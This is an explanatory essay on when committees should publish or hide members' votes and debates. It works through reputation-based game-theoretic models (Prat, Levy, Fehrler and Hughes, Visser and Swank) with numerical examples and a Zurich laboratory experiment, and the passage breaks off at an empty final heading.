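# Secret and public voting in committees: when hiding individual votes improves decisions

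## What can a committee hide about its votes, and what makes a decision better?

A committee is a small group that decides by voting, usually on behalf of others. Central banks set interest rates this way, regulators take advice on new medicines from expert panels, and universities promote professors by a vote of their colleagues. Each committee must also decide how much of the vote outsiders may see. It can publish each member's vote, only the totals, or only the decision. Philosophers have argued about this choice for more than two centuries, and economists have built mathematical models of it since about 2000.

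The usual argument for public voting is that people behave better when others can see what they do. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought that people give dishonest or mean votes "more readily in secret than in public". Yet many bodies choose secrecy. Robert's Rules of Order, the manual that many American clubs and assemblies follow, recommends a secret ballot for admitting members, for elections and for trials of members, as Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) point out in *Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees*. In some models, secrecy also leads to better decisions. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, found that with the right voting rule a committee that hides its members' votes may decide better than one that shows them. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public Versus Secret Voting in Committees*, found that public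 voting does better when members' bias is large and secret voting does better when it is not.

### Hidden from whom, how much, and for how long

A committee can hide a member's vote from colleagues or from outsiders, with different effects. Until July 2007, the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted aloud in turn, so everyone after the first speaker knew how earlier colleagues had voted. In August 2007 the panels began to vote simultaneously, at first by raising hands and a few months later electronically. Urfalino and Costa, in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the new procedure "secret-public" because members cannot see each other's votes while casting their own, but everyone can see them afterwards. This makes it harder to copy a colleague but doesn't help a member who worries about press coverage. In most of the economic models,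 "secret voting" instead means that outsiders never learn how each member voted.

When individual votes are secret, the models differ on what outsiders learn. In Levy's model, and in the main model of Name-Correa and Yildirim, outsiders see only the decision. In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's, they also see the number of votes on each side. The Reserve Bank of Australia began publishing its vote counts in July 2025, with a 6–3 vote to hold interest rates. It did not name the voters, and MPA's *Why did the RBA decide against cutting interest rates?* contrasted this with the Bank of England, which does. A 5–4 vote in March 2026, the closest split since the change according to the Shepparton News, was also published without names. But when the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board* reports a unanimous decision, readers know how every member voted.

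A committee can decide separately whether to hide the debate before the vote. Fehrler and Hughes, in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, compare committees that hide both debate and votes, publish only the votes, or make both public. A committee can also hide its members' interests. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, study panels whose members all report under their own names, and ask whether the public should learn each member's conflict of interest or only how many members lean each way.

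Committees also differ in how long they keep votes secret. The FDA panels hide votes only while members cast them, whereas the US Federal Reserve releases the transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years. The models mostly assume that secrecy is lasting and strict. Mattozzi and Nakaguma assume that no member can credibly tell outsiders afterwards how he or she voted. If members could, everyone who had voted correctly would do so, and the vote would effectively be public.

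### Two meanings of "better"

The same people sometimes vote one way in the open and another way in secret, as cases collected in *Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2010) show. In 1964 the congress of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, voted by roll call to exclude South Africa over apartheid, 58 to 30 with 26 abstentions. It then voted 58 to 56 against exclusion in a secret ballot. On an Alaskan council that selected judges, all seven members spoke in favour of a candidate, but the council then rejected the candidate 4 to 3 in a secret vote.

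The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing about a similar reversal in Poland, took the secret result to be the assembly's real wish. A follower of Mill could equally trust the open result, because members who must answer for their votes have to find reasons they can state publicly. Vermeule objects to Bentham's view because the difference between the two results cannot show which was better. Judging that requires a standard independent of the vote, and the models use two such standards.

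In most models of committee voting, one of two options is right, depending on a fact such as whether a medicine works. Members have to choose before they know this fact, and a voting rule is better if it makes the right choice more likely. The fact usually comes out later, so outsiders can compare the votes with it. One of the two possible mistakes may be worse than the other. In Fehrler and Hughes's model, where changing the status quo takes unanimity, publishing votes keeps members from pooling their information but also makes wrongful changes rarer. People who rely on the committee are therefore better off with public votes if a wrongful change is harmful enough.

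Some critics doubt that every decision has a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accepts that judgments of taste may not have one, and requires only that any correct answer not depend on who votes or how. Whether a medicine lowers mortality is a question that clearly meets this condition, but which painting a museum board should choose may not be.

Name-Correa and Yildirim use the second standard, the interests of those the decision affects. In their main model, no member is mistaken. For example, an academic promotion might depend on research, teaching and service, with each member knowing and caring about only one of them. The organisation values the average of the three, counts the status quo as zero, and promotes only if all members agree. A candidate worth +0.8 on research, +0.5 on teaching and −0.1 on service averages +0.4, so the organisation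 would gain from the promotion, but the member who cares about service votes no and it fails. A better voting rule here would lead members to give way on small objections, and a little outside pressure can have that effect.

It is less obvious whether the members' own comfort should count. The planner in Name-Correa and Yildirim's model considers the quality of the projects but not the blame that members suffer. The game theorist Ronen Gradwohl models voters who value their privacy, and he treats the quality of decisions and the welfare of voters as separate goals that can conflict. According to Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?*, he found that restricting what the public learns about votes can be harmful even when voters want privacy.

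### What independent votes are worth

For decisions about a fact, the basic calculation goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that each of three members has a 70% chance of being right, and that one member's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

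The second term has a factor of 3 because any one of the three may be the member who errs. With five members the majority is right when five, four or three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

Adding members in pairs keeps raising the figure towards 100%. But if the other four members copy the first, the five votes reflect only one person's information, and the committee is right 70% of the time, no better than that person alone.

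Copying is an extreme case, and much less can make a committee less accurate. Suppose that one of the three members always votes for option A, whatever the evidence, and that A and B are equally likely to be right. When A is right, the committee errs only if both of the other members err, so it is right 91% of the time. When B is right, both of the others must vote for B, which happens 49% of the time. The average is 70%, no better than one member deciding alone on the evidence. In a committee of five, one such member lowers accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%, the same as a committee of three who all follow the evidence. The effect is the same whether he wants to please a patron, look clever or get home early, because his vote no longer depends on what he knows.

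A committee needs many more members to make up for lower individual accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a committee whose members are each right 60% of the time needs 17 members for its majority to be right more than 80% of the time. It needs 71 members if each is right 55% of the time, and 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time.

These numbers overstate how well real committees decide. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, members who have read the same misleading report will still tend to err together. The calculation also assumes that members are equally able. If one member is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, an independent majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time. The two would do better to follow the expert, if they can tell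 who that is. So a member can do well to set aside a private opinion when there is good reason to think a colleague knows more, but decisions suffer when members do so for reasons unrelated to which option is right.

### The vocabulary of the models

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, extends this arithmetic to include members' motives. Its models of committees share a few terms, which a panel voting on a medicine can illustrate.

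The *prior* is the probability that everyone gives to an option before any private information arrives. If 80% of similar medicines have worked, the prior that this one works is 80%. A *signal* is one member's private information, such as her own reading of the trial data, which in this example is right 70% of the time. *Bayesian updating* combines the two by multiplying the prior for each possibility by the chance of seeing that signal if the possibility were true, then comparing the products. If her signal is that the medicine fails, "works" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and "fails" gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the chance that it works is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. She still expects it to work, but less confidently. If the prior had been 50%, the same signal would have left her 70% sure that it fails. Outsiders can use the same rule to judge a member's ability from her votes.

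A vote is *pivotal* when changing it would change the decision. In a committee of three, a member's vote is pivotal when the other two split, which happens 42% of the time with an even prior and 70% signals (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A member who cares only about the decision can ignore all other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant guilty. Her vote matters only if the others split 4–4, in which case four competent colleagues think him innocent, so she votes to acquit. Whether she is right to do so depends on the standard of proof. If all nine are equally reliable, the other eight votes cancel out and the probability of guilt is 70%, based on her own signal. That is enough if guilt need only be more likely than not, but too little for a conviction beyond reasonable doubt.

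An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no member gains by changing only their own. If the prior is even and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, all three panel members voting according to their signals is an equilibrium. When the other two split, their signals cancel out, and a member's own signal is the best guide left. But all three approving every medicine is also an equilibrium, because nobody is pivotal and so nobody gains by voting differently. A model can therefore have both a good equilibrium and a useless one under the same rules, and experiments are needed to find out which one people settle on.

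Mattozzi and Nakaguma write a member's payoff as the sum of one amount if the decision is right, another if it matches the member's bias, and a third that grows with the member's reputation for competence. A vote affects the first two only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the decision. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 to a member of the three-person panel, the prior is even, and her colleagues follow their signals. Voting against her own signal matters only in the 42% of cases where the others split, and there it lowers the chance of a right decision from 70% to 30%. Her expected loss is 0.42 × 0.4 × 100, or 16.8, so any reward above that will lead her to vote against her signal. In a committee of five, the threshold falls to 10.6. In a committee of 101, the other members split evenly about once in 77,000 votes, and the threshold is close to zero.

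A reward for the vote itself does not shrink as the vote becomes less likely to decide the outcome, because the member receives it either way. Publicity creates such rewards. They give members another reason to follow good evidence if outsiders reward correct votes, but a reason to ignore it if outsiders reward a particular answer.

### Why a mass election is a different case

Nearly every country now elects its parliament by secret ballot, but that practice is a poor guide for committees. Voters in an election are usually thought to speak only for themselves, so they may vote as they like and owe nobody an explanation. Mill rejected this view even for elections. He argued that a vote is power over other people, so the voter holds it in trust for the public, which is entitled to know how it was used. Democracies have not followed him on elections, but his argument fits central bankers and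 company directors much better, since they vote on behalf of citizens or shareholders who have to live with the result. Bentham made roughly this distinction. Vermeule recounts that he favoured the secret ballot in mass elections and, in general, open voting in legislative assemblies.

Mill allowed two exceptions to public voting. He accepted secret ballots in private clubs, where members voting on an applicant owe nothing to anyone else and secrecy avoids quarrels. He also accepted secrecy where public voting would make voters answer to a powerful person whose interests were worse for the public than the voters' own. The second exception can apply to a committee as easily as to an electorate.

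Patients may well have a claim to know how each member of a drug panel voted, but the models show why they might prefer to waive it, a possibility that Mill's argument leaves out. If members vote for the answer that will look best because they expect their names to be published, patients who insist on the claim get worse advice.

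## Why might experts who care about their reputation vote worse in public?

Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that knowing more about what an expert did can leave outsiders worse off when they can only think better or worse of her. Outsiders are usually in this position with committee members, whom they can rarely pay by results. Earlier economic theory seemed to favor publishing votes, because Bengt Holmström had proved in 1979 that an employer who can tie pay to results never loses by knowing more about what a worker did. Publishing would also seem to help if outsiders eventually learn which option was right, since an expert who wants to look able should then try to be right, and outsiders who saw her vote could give her credit for it.

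### One expert, watched in two ways

Prat distinguishes an expert's action from its consequences. For a fund manager, the action is buying particular shares, and the consequence is the fund's annual return. Some investors see only the return, while others also see which shares the manager bought. In Prat's model, the expert wants only to be thought competent, and neither she nor the people judging her know whether she is.

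His numerical example would fit an auditor who must report whether a company is hiding losses. The company is equally likely to have hidden losses or sound accounts, and the auditor is equally likely to be able or poor. A poor auditor is right half the time, whether or not there are hidden losses. An able auditor always finds hidden losses, but when the accounts are sound, she too is right only half the time.

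Suppose that auditors report honestly and outsiders can read the reports. If the company turns out to have hidden losses, an auditor who reported them is able with probability 2/3, and one who missed them is certainly poor. If the accounts turn out to be sound, either report leaves the probability at 1/2. An auditor who has found nothing wrong still sees a one-in-three chance of hidden losses, so her expected reputation from each report is:

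Reporting sound accounts: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

Reporting losses: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

The auditor does better by reporting losses that she did not find. Every auditor in her position would do the same, so honest reporting cannot last. In equilibrium, the report no longer depends on what the auditor found, and it is right only half the time.

Suppose that outsiders learn whether the report was right but not what it was. An honest auditor is right 5/8 of the time. A success raises the probability that she is able to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a failure, but the two figures, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the prior of 1/2.) She can improve her reputation only by being right, so she reports what she found. Outsiders get better reports and also learn something about her ability, which they cannot do when all auditors report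 the same thing. Revealing the result without the action is easier for a fund manager, whose investors can look at the annual return alone, than for an auditor.

Publishing the action does harm only when one finding is much "smarter" than the other. Prat calls a finding smart if an able expert is more likely to make it than a poor one. If able auditors raised false alarms on at most a quarter of sound companies, instead of half, they would still report honestly when their reports were published. Outsiders would then gain from reading the reports, because they would learn more about who was able. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest where the reports would reveal most about ability if auditors stayed honest. Outsiders have to commit in advance not to read the reports, and they will regret that commitment afterwards.

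An expert who ignores her own information to look smart risks being visibly wrong. Prat shows that fear of this holds her back, so publishing actions is more dangerous when their consequences are slow to appear or hard to judge. He infers that governments should not reveal a decision before people can see its results, and points out that even Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government implements it. His evidence from markets is weaker. American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, although pension investors question their managers about strategy while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. That fits the theory, but closer monitoring is only one of the explanations proposed in the study that compared the funds.

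### Why a vote against the odds looks clever

A committee cannot apply Prat's remedy exactly because outsiders always see its decision, so it can hide only the individual votes. Its members may also know more about themselves than Prat's expert does, and that changes which vote looks clever.

Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict public information too often, whether that information is the prior or someone else's recommendation. Some do not consult advisers even though the advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome distort their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to react against them.

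In *Decision making in committees*, she models a committee of several such people choosing between two options, such as keeping a policy or reforming it. Each member has her own signal about which option is right and alone knows how reliable it is. The members do not talk before they vote, and each wants outsiders to think her able. Outsiders do not know anyone's ability, but they later learn which option was right. They can compare each member's vote with the right option if voting is public, but if it is secret, they see only the group's decision and have to judge each member by that.

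A member with weak information should usually vote for the option that seemed more likely to be right beforehand. Able members have stronger information, so they sometimes know that the other option is right and vote for it. Outsiders therefore learn to treat a vote for the unlikely option as a sign of ability. When votes are public, this gives less able members a reason to vote for it too, and they do so more often than their information justifies.

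A much simpler model than Levy's can illustrate this with numbers. Option A is right with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. Half of all experts know which option is right, and the other half know only these probabilities. Each expert knows which group she is in. Outsiders see her vote, later learn which option was right, and then calculate the probability that she was informed.

Informed experts vote for the right option. Let *s* be the probability that an uninformed expert votes for B. If she votes for an option that proves wrong, outsiders know that she was uninformed and her reputation is zero. If A is right, everyone who voted for it was either informed or an uninformed expert who happened to choose A, so the probability that she was informed is

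0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *s*)) = 1 / (2 − *s*)

If B is right, the same calculation for an expert who voted for B gives 1 / (1 + *s*).

Suppose first that uninformed experts always vote for A, so that *s* is zero. Voting for A then earns an uninformed expert an expected reputation of 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3. Voting for B earns 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, because only informed experts ever vote for B and outsiders would take her for one of them. She switches to B. As more uninformed experts do this, a correct vote for B becomes less impressive, until both votes earn the same:

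0.6 / (2 − *s*) = 0.4 / (1 + *s*)

The solution is *s* = 0.2, so an uninformed expert chooses A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. She is then right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time, but she would be right 60% of the time if she always chose A. For any prior *p* in favour of A from one half to two thirds, the solution is *s* = 2 − 3*p*.

The distortion disappears once the prior reaches two thirds. At that point a vote for A earns at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 even if every uninformed expert chooses it, and a vote for B earns at most 1/3 even if outsiders take everyone who gets B right for an expert, so showing off by voting for B is too risky. When the prior is close to one half, uninformed experts vote for B nearly half the time, but this barely lowers their accuracy because A is hardly more likely to be right. Their accuracy falls most at a prior of 7/12, by only about 4.2 percentage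 points.

### What members do when outsiders see only the decision

Hiding the votes removes the reward for showing individual brilliance, but members still care about their reputation. Levy's less quoted finding is that secrecy distorts their votes in another way, because members judged by the group's decision lean towards whichever option the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which makes it even less likely to pass than the rule alone would make it.

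The three-member version of the example shows how this can happen. Suppose B is a reform that needs all three votes, and outsiders see only whether it passed. An uninformed member who cared only about the decision would always vote for B, because her vote matters only if both colleagues also vote for B, and either of them would veto B if they knew it was wrong. The committee would then err only when A is right and all three members are uninformed, and it would be right 92.5% of the time.

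Concern for reputation disrupts this arrangement. When a bad reform passes, outsiders know that all three members voted for it and that none of them was informed. When a good reform fails, outsiders know only that at least one member opposed it, and any particular member may have voted the right way. In equilibrium, the probability outsiders assign to a member being informed is 53% after a good reform passes and 34% after one is rejected. It is 55% after a bad reform is rejected and zero after one passes. Members therefore fear passing a bad reform more than rejecting a good one. Uninformed members vote against B about one time in ten, and the committee is right 89% of the time.

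### Why secrecy needs the right voting rule

Under secrecy, whoever chooses the voting rule also chooses the direction of the lean. In public, the rule has no such effect in the example, because outsiders judge each member by that member's own vote. An uninformed member votes for B 20% of the time whatever the rule. Levy concludes only that a secret committee may decide better when it has the right rule. The three-member committee, with A still 60% likely to be right, gives an idea of how much it matters to combine secrecy with the right rule.

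| Votes needed to choose B | Public voting: decision right | Secret voting, only the decision published: decision right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 95% |
| Two | 84% | 85% |
| Three | 69% | 89% |

Secret voting works best here when a single vote is enough to choose B. Uninformed members all vote for A, and any member who knows that B is right can overrule them alone. The committee errs only if B is right and nobody knows it. This rule is risky when votes are public, because one uninformed member who wants to look clever can make the committee choose B when A is right.

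With majority rule, hiding the votes makes the committee right only about one percentage point more often. If uninformed members all followed the prior, two of them could outvote a colleague who knew that B was right, and the majority would be right only 80% of the time. Public voting makes each uninformed member less accurate but raises the committee's accuracy to 84%, because their contrarian votes mean they no longer all make the same mistake. Whether worse votes lead to worse decisions therefore depends on how the voting rule combines them.

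Secrecy also can't make up for a bad voting rule. If the prior probability of A is 70%, uninformed members no longer show off in public. A public committee that needs only one vote to choose B is then right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a secret committee that needs three.

The example favors secrecy more than Levy's model does. Its informed members know the truth for certain, so the others gain a lot by leaving the decision to them. With a 60% prior and a rule that B needs three votes, the secret committee adopts B about 40% of the time and the public one only 9%. In *Decision making in committees*, by contrast, public committees accept reforms more often than secret ones. That part of her result evidently depends on how ability is spread among the members, or on some other detail the example leaves out, so it may not hold for every committee.

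### What if the assumptions fail?

Three of Levy's assumptions matter most: the truth comes out, members don't talk, and they know their own ability.

The truth about a medicine may emerge within a few years, but it is harder to tell whether an interest rate was right, because nobody sees what the economy would have done with a different one. If outsiders never learn the truth, they can judge an expert only by which option she chose, and a wrong vote for the unlikely option is never exposed. In the example, an uninformed expert then votes for B 40% of the time, as often as an informed one does, and is right only 52% of the time. With a prior *p* for A, she votes for B with probability 1 − *p*, so the distortion no longer disappears when *p* reaches two thirds.

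Most real committees talk before they vote. An uninformed member who found out which colleague knew the answer could vote the same way and be right. This would remove much of the distortion if the colleague spoke candidly and members who knew nothing admitted it, but members may not want to do either when they are being watched.

Whether experts know their own ability matters most. Suppose that half the experts still have perfect information and the other half have findings no better than a coin toss, but no expert knows which kind she is. Each then considers her finding 75% reliable before taking the prior into account. If it favours B, she concludes that B has a 2/3 chance of being right. If the truth will come out, voting for B is both the best advice and the best way to look able, so public voting does no harm. But if the truth never comes out, outsiders can judge a vote only by the fact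 that able experts find A 60% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time. A vote for A then makes an expert look slightly better, so everyone votes for A regardless of her finding, and the committee's information is lost.

| | Truth comes out | Truth never comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Experts know their own ability | Uninformed experts vote for B 20% of the time | Uninformed experts vote for B 40% of the time |
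| Experts do not know their own ability | All vote according to their findings | All vote for A |

### Contrarians and conformists

Models of watched experts therefore seem to contradict each other. In some, experts choose the likely option too often, and in others they don't choose it often enough. Lukyanov and Salakhov cite both Prat and Levy for the idea that transparency encourages conformism. That describes Prat's expert well, but Levy's uninformed committee member tries to stand out.

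Experts who know their own ability and experts who do not both imitate an able expert, but outsiders recognise ability differently in the two cases. When experts know their ability, the confident ones act on their information and the rest ought to follow the prior, meaning the option that was likelier to be right at the outset, so a vote against the prior is a sign of confidence. When experts do not know their ability, able and poor ones behave alike after the same finding, and only their findings can distinguish them. If able experts are equally good at recognising either option, they will find evidence for the likelier option more often than poor experts do. A vote for that option therefore looks smart, which draws a watched expert who does not know her own ability towards the prior.

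Prat reports that when experts have some information about their own ability, the pull towards conformity weakens but his main results remain. In his auditor example, the two options are equally likely beforehand, so the auditors have no prior to conform to and instead conform to the finding that takes skill to make. If skill helps experts recognise one answer more than the other, it can therefore distort their votes even when the truth later comes out.

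Concern for reputation can also encourage experts to follow the evidence. Lukyanov and Salakhov assume, like Prat, that experts do not know their own ability. But in their model the two options are equally likely to be right, able experts are equally good at recognising both, and the right option eventually becomes known. Under these assumptions, an expert who has a private reason to favour one option improves her expected reputation by reporting evidence against it.

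Popular opinion complicates the comparison because it can take the place of the prior. Levy (2007), in *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts*, describes members who hide their private views in public and vote according to popular sentiment about the decision instead of what they think is right. They may vote for the popular option to avoid looking foolish, or against it to look independent. Observers cannot tell from the votes alone who is following the evidence, since a lone dissenter may know something her colleagues do not or may want people to think so.

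A clinical trials specialist on a drug panel probably knows whether she has understood the data better than her colleagues. The risk is that she will dissent without good reason. A newcomer judging an unfamiliar kind of evidence cannot tell whether he has understood it better than the others, and if nobody will be able to check the answer for many years, he is more likely to vote for whatever everybody expected.

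## Do members share less information when outsiders are watching?

Levy's committee members vote without talking first. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2018), Fehrler and Hughes let members talk before voting and study how having outsiders listen affects the discussion.

The committee has two members and must choose between the status quo and a change, which are equally likely to be right. The change passes only if both members vote for it. Each member is either a "high type", who knows which option is right, or a "low type", whose signal is right with probability σ (sigma), which is more than one half but less than 1. Each member is a high type with probability *q* and knows his own type but not his colleague's.

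The two members first hold a straw poll, a non-binding vote in which they say at the same time which option their signal favours. They can then tell each other how good their information is before the final vote. Once the right option is known, outsiders estimate how likely each member is to be a high type, and members care only about these estimates.

Fehrler and Hughes compare three rules. Under secrecy, outsiders see only the decision. Under the second rule they also see each member's vote, and under full publicity they also see the straw poll and the conversation.

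### Why nobody admits ignorance in public

Under secrecy, outsiders see only the decision, so they must think equally well of both members, and neither member can gain by misleading the other. A high type says what he knows and a low type follows him. The committee can make a mistake only if both members are low types. Two low types follow their signals if the signals agree, and otherwise choose each option half the time.

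The experiment that tested the model set *q* at 0.25 and σ at 0.55. Two low types then meet 56% of the time. As a pair they are wrong 45% of the time, no less often than either would be alone, because a second weak signal either confirms the first or produces a tie. Whichever option is right, the predicted error rate is 25.3%:

0.75² × 0.45 = 0.253

Under full publicity, a low-ability member who admitted his ignorance would have a reputation of zero. He therefore makes the same claims about his ability as high-ability members do, so colleagues learn nothing from these claims.

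The straw poll still carries some information, but low types won't act on it if that means changing their position. Suppose a low type has spoken for the status quo and his colleague for the change. There is a 25% chance that she is a high type, whose signal is always right, so her signal is right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55, or 0.66. His is right with probability 0.55. Together, the two signals give the change a 62% chance of being right. But a high type never needs to switch between the straw poll and the vote, so anyone who switches must be a low type. Switching would therefore reduce his reputation to zero, while sticking to the status quo gives him a 38% chance of turning out right and passing for a possible high type. So he votes for the status quo, even though he believes the change is probably right.

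Since both members vote according to their own signals, each is right 66.25% of the time. A wrongful change requires two wrong signals, but one wrong signal is enough to block a change that should happen:

Error rate when the status quo is right: 0.3375² = 0.114

Error rate when change is right: 1 − 0.6625² = 0.561

The average is 33.8%, compared with 25.3% under secrecy. In Levy's model, a secret committee leans towards the status quo when change needs unanimity, but here the public committee does, because members who can talk in private can get around the voting rule.

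In theory, publishing the votes should do no harm if the debate stays closed. A low type can learn from his colleague in private before he votes in public, so the predicted error rate is again 25.3%. Two low types who disagree must settle on one option and both vote for it, because a committee with a high type always votes unanimously and a split vote would reveal that both are low types.

Fehrler and Hughes acknowledge a weakness in this prediction. A correct vote raises the probability that a member is a high type to only 33.5% if low types follow what high types tell them, but to 37.7% if low types have to rely on their own signals. High types therefore gain by withholding information from their colleagues.

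### When a cautious principal prefers publicity

The principal, meaning the person or public for whom the committee decides, gains from full publicity only if a wrongful change is harmful enough. To find the threshold, let *x* be the weight on getting the decision right when the status quo is right, and 1 − *x* the weight when change is right. Full publicity is then better if:

*x* × (0.253 − 0.114) > (1 − *x*) × (0.561 − 0.253)

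This holds when *x* is above about 0.69, meaning a wrongful change is at least 2.2 times as bad as a missed one. Patients who think approving a harmful medicine is three times as bad as rejecting a useful one would want a two-member drug panel of this kind to meet in public.

Publicity protects the status quo only because members who disagree cannot change anything, not because it gives the panel better evidence. A secret committee that shared all its information, and kept the status quo whenever two low types disagreed, would make just as few wrongful changes as a public one (11.4%). It would miss 39.2% of the changes that should happen, compared with 56.1% for the public committee.

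Members who care only about their reputation would not keep to that arrangement. Outsiders would know that a decision for the status quo often came from two low types who disagreed, so they would give more credit for a correct change, and those pairs would start to choose change. But if members, like the principal, care enough about avoiding wrongful changes, secrecy with a presumption for the status quo is the better choice.

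### Able members kept quiet

In May 2013, 132 students at two Zurich universities played this game for money. In each of 20 rounds, the computer put them into new groups of two voters and one observer. It then picked either a blue jar, which stood for the status quo, or a red jar. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held 11 red balls and 9 blue ones. High types received a ball of the jar's colour, while low types received a ball drawn at random from the jar.

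After the straw poll, the voters could chat for 90 seconds before voting. The observer saw whatever the rule allowed, learned the colour of the jar, and estimated the probability that a voter was a high type. The voter earned more if this estimate was higher. Observers earned more for accurate estimates.

| Share of wrong decisions (prediction in brackets) | Status quo right | Change right | Overall |
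|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, only the decision published | 28.3% (25.3%) | 25.8% (25.3%) | 27.0% (25.3%) |
| Votes published, debate closed | 15.5% (25.3%) | 46.1% (25.3%) | 30.8% (25.3%) |
| Votes and debate published | 15.8% (11.4%) | 50.7% (56.1%) | 33.3% (33.8%) |

When change was right, publishing only the votes raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, and publishing everything raised it by 25. Both increases are highly significant (p < 0.001), meaning that gaps this large would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments if the rules made no difference. The improvements when the status quo was right are less certain but still significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.024). A 2015 version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports no significant difference between the two public rules in either case.

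The evidence that publicity causes more mistakes overall is much weaker. The gap between 27.0% and 33.3% is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment establishes that publicity made committees more reluctant to change the status quo, whether or not change was the right decision. Observers earned three times as many points for a correct decision when the status quo was right as when change was right, which corresponds to an *x* of 0.75. They should therefore have gained from publicity, and they did, but the gain was small and statistically insignificant.

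Private conversation failed to protect committees with public votes partly because high types misused it. They lied about their signal in 19% of straw polls and stayed silent in another 5%, but did neither when votes were secret. The observers' estimates explain the difference. When votes were secret, a wrong committee decision lowered a member's rating by 48 points out of 100. When votes were public, a member's own wrong vote lowered it by 35 points and the committee's decision had no measurable effect, so high types could let a colleague vote wrongly without hurting their own ratings.

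Low types contributed to the problem too. When two of them disagreed and change was right, the committee missed the change 76% of the time with public votes and a closed debate, compared with 54% under secrecy. Each abandoned his own signal only about a third of the time, and the change could pass only if exactly one of them did. With so few such committees, the difference is just short of statistical significance.

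Members shared less information, and were less truthful, under full publicity. Under secrecy, 92% told their colleague how good their information was, and almost all of them told the truth. In front of the observer, only half mentioned it. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. One student told another that "you can really give up on the chat."

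Even so, the students were more honest than the model predicts. In the model, low types never change their vote under full publicity, but in the experiment they followed a colleague who claimed to know the answer in 47% of cases. This cost them only 0.65 Swiss francs on average, because observers gave too much credit to people who ended up voting correctly. Full publicity still did more harm than public votes alone when a high type knew that change was right and his colleague's signal pointed the other way. These committees never erred under secrecy, but they erred 23% of the time when only the votes were public and 45% of the time when everything was public.

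### When disagreement looks like incompetence

Low-ability members hide their ignorance because they are aware of it. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) study members who don't know their own ability and who instead hide that they disagreed.

Two members decide whether to carry out a project. Each is able with probability π. Able members read the evidence correctly, so two able members always agree, while a poor member's reading is no better than a coin toss. Members care about both the project and their reputation. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right.

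Suppose that each member has a probability π of 2/3 of being able. Two members never disagree if both are able, and disagree half the time otherwise. Outsiders would put the probability that a given member is able at 77% if they knew the two had agreed, and at 40% if they knew the two had disagreed. Once the committee has decided, both members, including the one who lost the argument, therefore want outsiders to believe that they agreed all along. Visser and Swank call this a united front. They quote Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who recommended it: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public".

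Every committee claims to agree, so outsiders ignore the claim and look at the decision. In the model, the project loses money on average, so it is worth carrying out only if both members have favourable evidence. When outsiders see it go ahead, they infer that the members agreed and put the chance that each is able at 77%. A rejection may follow agreement or disagreement, so outsiders then put the chance at 61%. Members who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes approve a project when their evidence conflicts, even though they expect it to lose money.

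This draws the committee towards the option that seemed less likely to be right beforehand, as in Levy's model of public voting, but here the reason is that members want to appear to have agreed, and the risky option requires agreement. The effect disappears in a larger committee with an odd number of members if the project is worth doing whenever a simple majority has favourable evidence, because approval and rejection then imply the same amount of agreement.

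A closed debate does not always make members candid with each other. Members who care equally about their reputation want the same decision and share what they know, but if one cares more than the other, he has a reason to exaggerate the case for the project to win his colleague's vote. The 2005 version of *On Committees of Experts* compares this with the American decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Two CIA officials who had helped to develop the plan argued for it especially strongly. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who attended the White House meetings, later admitted that he had hesitated to object because it might seem presumptuous for a professor to contradict the heads of major government institutions. Keeping outsiders away would not have helped him, because he was worried about how the others in the meeting would see him.

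It is less clear whether publicity would do harm when members do not know their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes argue that it would not, because once such a member has stated his evidence in public, his reputation no longer depends on his vote, and he has no reason to stick to a view he now thinks is wrong. Visser and Swank suspect that publicity makes members more reluctant to show differences of opinion. Fehrler and Hughes's argument seems to require that members cannot discuss their evidence before they speak in public, but Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, expect them to meet privately beforehand.

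### Looking for the united front in a laboratory

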